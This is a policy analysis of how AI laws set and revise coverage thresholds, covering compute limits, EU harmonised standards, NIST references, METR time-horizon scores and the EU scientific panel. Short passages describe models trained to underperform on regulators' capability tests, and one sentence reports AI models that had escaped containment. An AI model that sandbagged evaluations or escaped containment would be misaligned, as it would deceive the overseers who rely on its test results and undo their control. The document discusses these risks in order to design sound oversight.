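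States can set stricter workplace exposure limits than the federal government. California's limit for trichloroethylene (TCE), an industrial solvent, has been 25 parts per million (ppm) since 1988, while the federal limit is 100 ppm. In November 2026 a state board proposed lowering California's limit to 0.24 ppm, after finding that a full career of exposure at 25 ppm would cause 106 cancers per 1,000 workers, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). By contrast, in June the federal agency, OSHA (2026), described 16 pending proposals on chemicals as changes to respirator rules, intended partly to reduce compliance costs.

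AI legislators should pay especially close attention to the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act's test, whether models "present catastrophic risk", could become as demanding as OSHA's "significant risk" test if courts required a numerical estimate. OSHA could base such an estimate on decades of data on sick workers, but AI regulators have no record of past catastrophes to use. A statute could avoid this problem by allowing a regulator to act on tests of what a model can do, without estimating the probability of harm.

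The Clean Air Act offers a precedent, since Congress named the pollutants and the Environmental Protection Agency can require controls on their sources without first proving that each pollutant is dangerous. The agency must review its standards for those sources at least every eight years, whereas OSHA has no duty to review its limits.

OSHA's difficulty with feasibility is less relevant to AI. OSHA's rules can affect hundreds of industries, each with different equipment, while an AI threshold would probably cover a few dozen companies with similar technology.

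### A temporary listing for AI models

A law could combine DEA's quick start with a class defined by capability and a fixed date for the final decision. It might have these rules:

- **Start:** the regulator can list a class for 12 months, after 30 days' notice, if tests show that a model gives substantial help with a specified danger, such as making a biological weapon.
- **Coverage:** the class includes every model that reaches a stated score on the regulator's test.
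- **Testing:** developers must run the test before releasing any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and again after major updates.
- **Duties:** developers of listed models must report incidents and protect the weights from theft.
- **End:** the listing lapses unless the regulator publishes evidence that the capability is dangerous in practice. It can extend the listing once, by six months, if its study is already under way.

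Suppose the regulator lists a class on 1 April 2027 because of model A, which used 5 × 10^25 operations. On 1 September, while the regulator is still studying the danger, another company releases model B, which has no connection with A and reaches the same score with 3 × 10^25 operations.

If the regulator had listed A by name, the duties would not apply to B, and the regulator would have to start again with B. A threshold just below A's compute, such as 4 × 10^25, would also miss B. The test score brings B under the duties, and the company learns this before release, when it can still decide not to publish the weights.

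The capability-based class also helps at the end of the year. A's developer may have withdrawn A by then, and a study of A alone would cover a model nobody uses. The regulator can instead confirm the listing with evidence from B and later models, because the question is whether the capability is dangerous.

Efficiency gains would eventually let some models as capable as A avoid the testing requirement. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match A with 10^25 operations after about 18 months, the longest the listing could run without confirmation. If it rose tenfold each year, this would take only about eight months, and some models could avoid testing before the study was finished. The regulator would therefore need the power to lower the 10^25 figure during the listing.

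Developers could also train a model to do badly on the test, so the regulator would need access to the model to run its own versions of the test. A company that opposed the listing might withhold data until the time limit passed. The law could prevent this by pausing the time limit while a request for information was overdue.

The hardest choice is what happens if the evidence is still unclear at the deadline. Under DEA's system the restriction ends, while under REACH the company loses its freedom to use the substance at the sunset date. For a listing that requires only testing, reporting and security, DEA's default is reasonable because it lets the regulator act early without making a weakly supported rule permanent. If the listing could keep a model off the market, an automatic end would matter more to the developer, but it could also allow a dangerous model onto the market because the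 regulator had not finished its work.

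## Technical standards and outside metrics written into AI laws

A legislature can let an outside body update part of a law by naming a technical standard or published metric that the body maintains. When the body issues a new version, companies' duties can change without a vote. The EU's AI Act and some American state laws already use outside standards to describe good practice. None of the main AI laws uses an outside capability score to decide which models it covers, though such a score could in principle replace a compute threshold.

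### Static and dynamic references

Incorporation by reference gives an outside document legal effect by naming it. A static reference adopts one edition, which stays in force until lawmakers change the reference. OSHA's exposure limits went out of date this way, while the hygienists' association that wrote the original list kept revising it.

A dynamic reference covers whatever edition of a standard is current. Suppose a law gives a defence to companies that follow the latest version of a safety framework, and in 2028 the framework's publisher adds a new kind of test. A company that ignores the test loses the defence, although no legislator has voted on the change.

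US federal agencies may not write dynamic references into their rules, because the Office of the Federal Register approves references only to a specific edition of a standard. Legislatures have more freedom. Ohio's 2018 data security law gives a defence to businesses that follow one of several cybersecurity frameworks, and allows them a year to adapt when a framework changes. That grace period removes much of the unfairness of a dynamic reference and has few drawbacks.

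### Harmonised standards in the EU

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the method to EU product safety law.

The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the listing names an edition. If CEN and CENELEC revise a standard in 2028, the new edition will therefore have no legal effect until the Commission lists it. Before a standard is listed, officials check whether its text accurately reflects the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Parliament and Council do not have to vote again.

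Standards can update what companies must do, but they cannot change which models have systemic-risk duties, because Article 40 does not cover the classification rules that contain the 10^25 threshold. It covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of general-purpose model providers.

The first standards arrived late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had reported in 2024 that committees were struggling to agree on what to write. To save time, the two bodies decided that a draft could skip its final vote after a successful consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then be held for the next edition.

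The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, which is how a company documents and controls its work on AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it gained legal effect on 14 October. That was 41 months after the request. The responsible committee has 18 publications and another 35 in development, according to a fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. So far, only EN 18286 carries the presumption of conformity.

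The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, apply from 2 December 2027. The cybersecurity standard is expected in January 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*) and the logging standard on 30 May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). If the Commission again takes three months to list a standard, companies will have about three months to apply the logging standard before the rules take effect.

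Parliament and Council had already postponed these rules once. Relying on technical standards was meant to spare legislators a vote, but it forced them to hold one on the postponement. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), attributes part of the burden on companies to late standards.

### Common specifications

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal poorly with fundamental rights. It can do so only if there is also no suitable standard listed and none expected within a reasonable period. A company that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

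The missed deadlines would meet part of this test for high-risk systems, but the Commission does not appear to have used the power. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked whether the Commission would use it if the standards proved inadequate.

The fallback is not yet available for general-purpose models because the Commission must first request standards, and it had not done so by October 2026. Providers can follow a code of practice instead, but the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

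### NIST's framework in American state laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and a companion profile for generative AI. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses, such as systems meant to encourage self-harm. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

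The Texas reference is dynamic, so federal politics can affect it. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework. If NIST revised the profile in a similar way, what counts as good practice in Texas would change without a vote by the state legislature. Companies can choose other frameworks, which reduces the effect of such changes but also lets them pick the least demanding one.

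NIST's documents describe processes but don't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Two companies could follow the same advice, measure the same risk and make opposite decisions about releasing a model, and a court might find that both substantially complied.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a similar defence to companies that followed the latest version of NIST's main framework, and let the attorney general approve alternatives. The legislature postponed the act and then, before anyone could use the defence, replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions. The new law drops the risk-management duties that included the reference to NIST.

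### Standards that the law does not name

Some clauses refer to widely accepted standards without naming a document. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The EU's rules for high-risk systems refer to the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

Such clauses cannot go out of date, but companies may disagree about what the clauses require. Frontier AI has few settled practices, and the companies covered by the law help create them. If every leading developer stopped running an expensive test, it would be hard to argue that the test was still an industry-consensus practice.

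Accounting law has reduced this problem. US securities law relies on "generally accepted" accounting principles, and since 2002 it has set conditions for the private body whose principles the securities regulator may recognise. Companies know whose principles to follow, and the regulator can withdraw its recognition. SB 53 has no equivalent, but the uncertainty does less harm because the clause mainly requires developers to describe their approach.

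### Private lawmaking

Critics object that references to standards let private bodies make law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that allowed a majority of coal producers to set wages and hours for their competitors. But in *Consumers' Research* (2025), a case on telephone subsidies, the Court allowed a private company to help calculate the charges because the communications regulator had final authority over them.

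State constitutions can be stricter about giving power to private bodies. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that charged cotton growers for pest control. The Texas AI defence is safer from such a challenge because NIST is a public agency and no company has to follow its profile. A statute that required companies to follow every future edition of a private standard would be much easier to challenge.

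The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have to make political as well as technical choices. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* describes these as discretionary choices about how to design and use high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights. For example, the acceptable error rate for a hiring tool depends partly on how much unfair treatment society will tolerate.

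The inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. It ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman found that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. The Commission's review is the best answer to the objection about private lawmaking, though it requires time and in-house expertise. Listing new editions automatically would be faster but would skip that review.

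### Access to paid standards

Standards bodies usually sell their documents, so people may have to pay to read rules with legal effect. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal because harmonised standards are part of EU law and there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

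The judgment gives people access on request, but it does not abolish copyright in standards or require free publication. Access to drafts is a separate question. In April 2026, the Ombudsman asked how the Commission would handle requests for documents about the drafting of AI standards (Anjinho, 2026).

American courts have reached similar results on different legal grounds. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that anyone may copy a model building code once a town has enacted it. In 2023 another appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards named in federal regulations, because non-commercial posting was fair use. The publishers kept their copyright, so the ruling gives less protection to a business that wants to resell the texts.

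Standards bodies reply that they fund their work by selling standards. A government could fund it instead, as the United States does for NIST, whose framework is free. Charging for standards is harder to justify when laws use dynamic references, because a small company may have to buy each new edition just to learn whether its duties have changed.

### Who sits on the committees

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the committee writing the EU's AI standards and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies. Companies have much of the expertise, and they can pay employees to attend years of meetings. They also benefit from standards that match what they already do.

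CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The process was therefore open to at least one consumer group, but one group can do little to protect consumers when most of the other members have a commercial interest. Paying public-interest experts for their time would help more than inviting them.

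### Which outside metric could replace compute

A law could also use an outside metric to define which models it covers. The simplest metric would be a score on one benchmark, but developers can train for a single test, and once one model scores 95%, a better one can't score much higher.

An index of many benchmarks is harder to max out than a single benchmark. Epoch AI's index combines dozens of benchmarks by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so new benchmarks or results can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. This is a serious problem for a law that raises its threshold by a fixed number of points each year, but less so for a law with a fixed threshold, which only needs the index to rank models correctly.

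SB 1047's abandoned performance test named no benchmark, and the federal government's cyber benchmarks are classified, so companies can't check a public score for either. The best-known public alternative is the time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

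P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the AI usually finishes much sooner.

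In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A threshold based on time horizons would cover efficient and distilled models that a compute threshold misses. But it would measure only some kinds of danger, since a model could have a long horizon in software and little knowledge of biology. Horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR (2026) reported in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done by using a computer by sight. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November tests included tasks that require judgment,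 and its staff did not find any AI-designed evaluation useful.

### A ten-hour threshold

Suppose a law had applied in March 2026 to every model with a 50% time horizon above ten hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then led METR's list. The table, based on an analysis by METR (2026), shows the model's score under different methods.

| Method | Time horizon | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours | Yes |
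| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | About 10.5 hours | Yes |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | About 8.4 hours, very uncertain | No |
| Leaving out tasks available to the public | 7.2 hours | No |
| Changing its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes | 9 hours | No |

The last row is the most awkward for a law, because a developer could have brought a model under the threshold by improving it. If the model had done better on easy tasks, a steeper curve would have fitted its results, and its score would have fallen by three hours.

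The drop in the score when public tasks are excluded came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, so the drop is probably due to a few tasks having a large effect on the score. The 12-hour score from the standard method is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact figure literally.

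### Saturation and changes of method

A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that their results no longer show which is better. Most of the tasks METR used to estimate its first time horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted when it introduced a larger set. By May, METR was warning that scores above 16 hours on the larger set were unreliable, and in November it reported results on harder tasks.

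Further replacements will take a lot of work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours will become about 270 in a year. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. A law whose threshold followed the frontier would need new tasks every year. Keeping the threshold at ten hours would reduce the work, because the law would need many tasks close to ten hours but not the longest ones.

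METR also corrected an error in its statistical model on 3 March 2026, and the correction lowered recent models' scores by up to 20%. A model with a published horizon of 12 hours could have dropped to 9.6 hours and fallen outside the law. A static reference to the old method would have preserved the error, while a dynamic reference would have let METR decide who was covered. The EU's solution for standards would also work here, with a public authority reviewing each new version before giving it legal effect.

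Some choices in measuring time horizons have no obviously correct answer, such as whether to account for people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doing so would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the trend is much more reliable than any one model's score.

Fithian (2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that moving from a 3-minute time horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a formula that treated every tenfold increase as the same gain in capability would be wrong.

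### Gaming, access and timing

High scores attract customers and investors, but a legal threshold would give some developers a reason to want low ones. A company could train a model to fail or submit a version that performs badly with METR's tools. METR makes crude tricks harder by adjusting its tools to each model and checking whether the model had enough computing budget, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

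When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A regulator relying on such an evaluator would need its own legal right to see the evidence.

METR does not test every model, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. If coverage depended on a published score, a model that METR had not tested would be exempt. The law would have to require developers to arrange a test and give a public body the power to choose or replace the tester.

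Because a model's time horizon is known only after training, it cannot trigger duties that must begin during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. A compute threshold can trigger those duties, and regulators could then use the time-horizon score to decide which models need further safeguards before release. Because the score has wide error ranges, it should create only a rebuttable presumption that a model needs them.

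Time horizons could also help keep a compute threshold current. A law could require the regulator to review the threshold whenever several models trained with less compute exceeded a stated horizon. An error in the scores would then cause an unnecessary review, which is much less harmful than wrongly exempting a dangerous model.

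## Experts, evidence and lobbying in threshold revisions

Anyone who revises a compute threshold needs to know how much compute developers use and what their models can do. Developers hold most of this information, and they gain or lose money when the threshold moves. The EU has recruited a large panel of independent experts to help with such judgments, but by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any advice from them on the threshold of 10^25 operations.

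### The EU's scientific panel

Under the AI Act, a scientific panel advises the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The Commission lists Yoshua Bengio among the members and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and notes that most members work in academia.

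*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts between August 2025, when the rules on AI models began to apply, and August 2026, when the Commission gained full enforcement powers. But the panel had no members for the first ten months of that period.

The panel's tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks, helping to develop evaluation methods, and advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. It has no formal role in changing the compute threshold, but the Commission could ask for its advice and recruited some of its members for their expertise in measuring compute. The panel's secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential information, so if the panel recommended a new threshold, outsiders could see whether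 the Commission followed the advice.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. It can issue one if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

Suppose a company uses distillation to train a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, and a panel member finds that the model matches the leading ones. The member can prepare an alert without a request from the Commission. At least 31 of the panel's 60 members must vote for it. The alert has to describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the company.

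Once the panel has sent a complete alert and answered any questions from the AI Office, the Office has two weeks to decide what to do. After informing the AI Board, it can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or request safety measures. Otherwise it must close the alert. If the investigation supports the panel's suspicion, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

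The Commission must consider an alert but does not have to act on it. Article 90 of the EU AI Act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, and the implementing regulation does not require the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert. Publishing them would make it harder for the Commission to ignore a well-founded warning.

An alert can correct the threshold's mistakes for individual models, but it cannot change the threshold itself. Several alerts about models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would, however, be good evidence that the compute threshold excludes some capable models.

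### The panel's independence

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests, including relevant interests of close family, and update it when circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss members who break these rules.

The ban does not cover former employees of developers, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both worked at OpenAI. Excluding such people would have deprived the panel of some of its best knowledge of how companies train models, so declarations are a reasonable compromise. The rule is harder to apply to an expert whose employer tests models for developers, because it refers to the expert's own contracts.

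The panel is less independent of the Commission. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's secretariat. The Commission also chooses which members work on each task. It pays them only for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid. The Commission should pay for that work too, because the AI Office most needs the warnings it did not ask for.

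The panel's access to company data is also limited. A member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but only with the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse. If it agrees, only that member and up to two colleagues may see the data. Most of the panel would have to rely on their account of the data when voting on an alert.

So far the scientific panel has worked mainly on urgent safety problems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. On 23 November 2026, members discussed their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account does not mention an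 alert or the compute threshold.

### The Joint Research Centre's studies

Before the panel existed, the Joint Research Centre assembled 15 outside experts, who worked from September 2024 to June 2025. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) released their six studies on classifying AI models, which had informed the Commission's guidelines. The studies give their authors' views, not the Commission's.

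*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben and colleagues, recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations. It proposes that the threshold cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and be reviewed twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how far efficiency has advanced. The paper recommends lowering the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many older models.

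Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they drew much of their guidance from limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, and that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 operations, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to justify choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 based on workload.

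Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a test based on benchmarks. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a statistical technique called principal component analysis can reduce many scores to a few underlying measures of capability. In earlier research they cite, three such measures explained 97% of the variation between models.

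Their method has four steps:

1. The regulator chooses a varied set of benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming.
2. It tests each model on some of them first, and drops models that do badly.
3. It combines the remaining models' scores, using weights from the statistical analysis.
4. It compares each result with that of a reference model, and treats models that reach the reference level as having high-impact capabilities.

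This would cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses, but regulators would have to keep the reference model current too. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as their example. Many ordinary models could now match it, so a regulator that kept it as the reference would cover far too many models. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the reference model and the testing rules every six months, and suggest measures against developers who deliberately make their models score badly.

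*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses which models count as general-purpose. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, since even a weak model's biases can do large-scale harm if many people use it. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining capability tests with tests of how safely a model behaves.

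The Commission therefore had a choice of methods by late 2025, so a lack of proposals does not explain why it postponed work on the qualitative criteria a few months later.

Marius Hobbhahn, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo wrote studies for the Joint Research Centre and later joined the scientific panel. They know the subject well, but the Commission should ask other panel members to review the methods these three helped to design.

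### Who has asked for what in Europe

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, and in 2025 Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Bertuzzi reported that the experts also wanted a mechanism for rebuttal. Article 52 already allowed providers to rebut the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted an easier route.

The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They explained in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A longer list would include many companies they had not designed the code for.

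In Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that many models had probably exceeded the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He wanted the EU to adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks.

Industry's requests were more detailed. The German parliament's lobby register contains an unsigned submission, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which asks the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before August 2025. The submission also asks for special treatment of platforms that host other companies' models, so its author probably runs one. The author is unlikely to be Meta, because the submission argues that the licence for Meta's Llama 4 is too restrictive to count as open-source.

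The submission accepts compute as the best quantitative proxy for now but asks for a capability test as an optional alternative. If companies could choose between the tests, a weak model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would rightly be exempt under the capability test. But a distilled model that matched the leading models with 5 × 10^24 operations would also be exempt, under the compute test. A regulator that wants to cover such models has to be able to apply either test itself.

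The paper also made two requests about how companies count compute. It proposed excluding compute used to generate synthetic data, arguing that developers cannot trace how much of the data ends up in the final training set. It also objected to a draft rule that would have added the compute used to modify a model to the original developer's total. Under that rule, a small company could have acquired systemic-risk duties by making a minor safety improvement to a model trained with just under 10^25 operations.

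The final guidelines still count private synthetic data, but they use the one-third rule for modifiers instead of the combined total. The author got the change it wanted on modified models, though others may have asked for it too. The argument about safety improvements was sound, and the Commission had good reason to accept it no matter who made it.

### California's unpublished comments

As of early December 2026, the California Department of Technology did not appear to have published the comments it received on its definitions. The public therefore cannot tell what companies, academics and civil society groups asked for, or compare their evidence with the department's first recommendations.

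The department should publish the comments with its report. Since it told contributors not to submit confidential information, it has little reason to withhold them.

### Why regulators depend on developers

Companies decide whether and when to reveal their training compute. Eighteen months after the Joint Research Centre's experts had finished their work, Anthropic stated that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations. It presumably knew the figures for its earlier models in 2025, when Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 as the new EU threshold.

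Developers can also time their disclosures to influence a threshold. Suppose a law sets its threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A developer that announces a run of 3 × 10^27 raises the threshold to 3 × 10^26, which exempts its own and its competitors' models that fall below the new level. If it keeps the run secret, the threshold doesn't change. Erben and colleagues warn that fixed review dates and continuous expert assessment would also give companies reasons to disclose strategically.

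Regulators can check a reported figure by calculating it in two ways. The first is the chip-based formula in the Commission's guidelines. The second uses the size of the model and its training data:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a more detailed calculation.

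The two methods can give results that differ by up to a factor of two even when a company is honest. If a company reports 9 × 10^24 operations based on its chips, and the model's size and data imply 3 × 10^25, the regulator has good reason to investigate. But if they imply 1.5 × 10^25, the company could still be honest, even though the first figure is below the EU threshold and the second is above it. A dishonest company could also falsify both figures, because it supplies the data for both. Records from cloud providers or electricity meters would be harder to falsify, but Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act gives the Commission clear authority to get data from cloud providers.

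They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This check is particularly useful because it could reveal either that the company reported too little compute or that it trained so efficiently that the threshold no longer identifies capable models.

Independent evaluators can test capabilities directly, but they usually need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model or internal data. METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic shows why a regulator cannot rely on voluntary access. The European Commission has had its own power to demand access since August 2026. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should be allowed to do such tests. In the November open letter described by Uuk, campaigners complained that the Act's strictest duties still depend on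 what companies declare about themselves.

### What the decision-maker has to show

Laws differ in the evidence they require for a revision and in whether anyone must explain a decision to leave a threshold alone.

| Law or bill | What the decision-maker must consider | What it must explain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether the threshold reflects the state of the art | A change, but not a decision to keep the threshold |
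| California, SB 53 | Recent evidence and five listed factors | Its recommendations, in a yearly report |
| US FRONTIER Act bill | Listed factors, including algorithmic efficiency | Whether an increase is warranted, at least every two years |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Nothing specific to the compute threshold | Nothing at fixed intervals |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capabilities | Nothing in public |

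A list of factors helps outsiders judge a decision. GAO could show how incomplete the president's reports on supercomputer exports were because Congress had specified what they must cover. But a list does not give the decision-maker any evidence. California's department has the most detailed instructions on compute thresholds, but it cannot demand compute figures. The Commission can demand them, though it has no list of factors to follow and no duty to report.

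Publishing a decision at fixed intervals is more valuable than a longer list, provided the regulator also publishes decisions to change nothing. Each decision should state how many models the regulator believes are above the threshold, which capable models are below it, and how reliable the figures are. A regulator could give totals and ranges without revealing any company's compute.

### Arnold and Bernardo's proposals

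Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, offered the fullest set of proposals for updating AI definitions. They work at the Institute for Law & AI but gave their own views in these comments to the working group, which Governor Newsom had commissioned. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" because a law without it may soon stop covering what it was meant to cover.

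They identify three obstacles: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law too far, and agencies may lack the necessary expertise. Their main remedies are to include a clause stating the law's purpose, hold reviews at predictable times, assign updates to a body with enough expertise and data, and limit the changes that body can make.

They cite the final version of SB 1047 as a warning, saying it had no way to update its definitions apart from an inflation adjustment. They are mistaken, because the enrolled bill required new compute thresholds every year. But their broader worry was justified, since legislators removed the updating power from SB 53 five months later.

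That episode also poses a problem for Arnold and Bernardo's proposals. The power in the July 2025 draft already came with limits and a list of factors, much as they recommend, but these did not satisfy business groups. Careful drafting can reduce the risk of overreach, but it may not persuade opponents who want a weaker law.

The rest of the record supports some of the remedies more than others:

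- **Purpose clauses** can restrain an updater. The EU's "state of the art" condition means that the Commission cannot raise the threshold just to help French and German firms.
- **Fixed reviews** work only if the deadline applies to the decision. American officials must review the list of dangerous pathogens every two years, but they often finish years late.
- **Expertise** does not guarantee action. The Commission has had advice from specialists since 2024 and has not changed its threshold.
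- **Limits on the options** can do harm if they point the wrong way. The FRONTIER Act bill's increase-only power is an example.

Arnold and Bernardo's sample purpose clause is better than most of those in force. It would let a regulator cover models that are the most advanced in at least one field, or that substantially increase a specified risk. Under the second criterion, the regulator could cover a dangerous model that was no longer at the frontier, which California's targets do not clearly permit.

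They also recommend tools that reduce the pressure on the threshold, such as lighter duties for small firms. The regulator could exempt a model that had contributed to no serious risk after months of use, or one that people had stopped using. These exemptions would address the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, without exempting every other model of the same size.

### Industry's role

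Companies have a good case for being involved because they know how they train models, when they can predict their compute, and which counting rules are impossible to follow. Officials who do not consult them will write rules with avoidable mistakes, as in the draft rule that could have discouraged safety improvements. Even the independent experts at the Joint Research Centre relied partly on conversations with company employees.

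Officials risk relying on companies for the conclusion as well as the facts, as the US government did when it raised its supercomputer limit in 2002. Companies can also afford to take part in every consultation, while few organisations have the money to argue for a lower threshold year after year.

A higher threshold is not always in a company's interest. CCIA correctly complained that Korea's compute threshold would miss DeepSeek-V3, but the capability test it wanted would also have brought DeepSeek, a competitor of its members, under the law.

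The European record does not show that industry has captured the process. The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026, despite pressure from companies and two of the EU's largest governments. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, the same number as the unsigned industry submission, but for their own reasons, so agreement with industry is weak evidence of capture.

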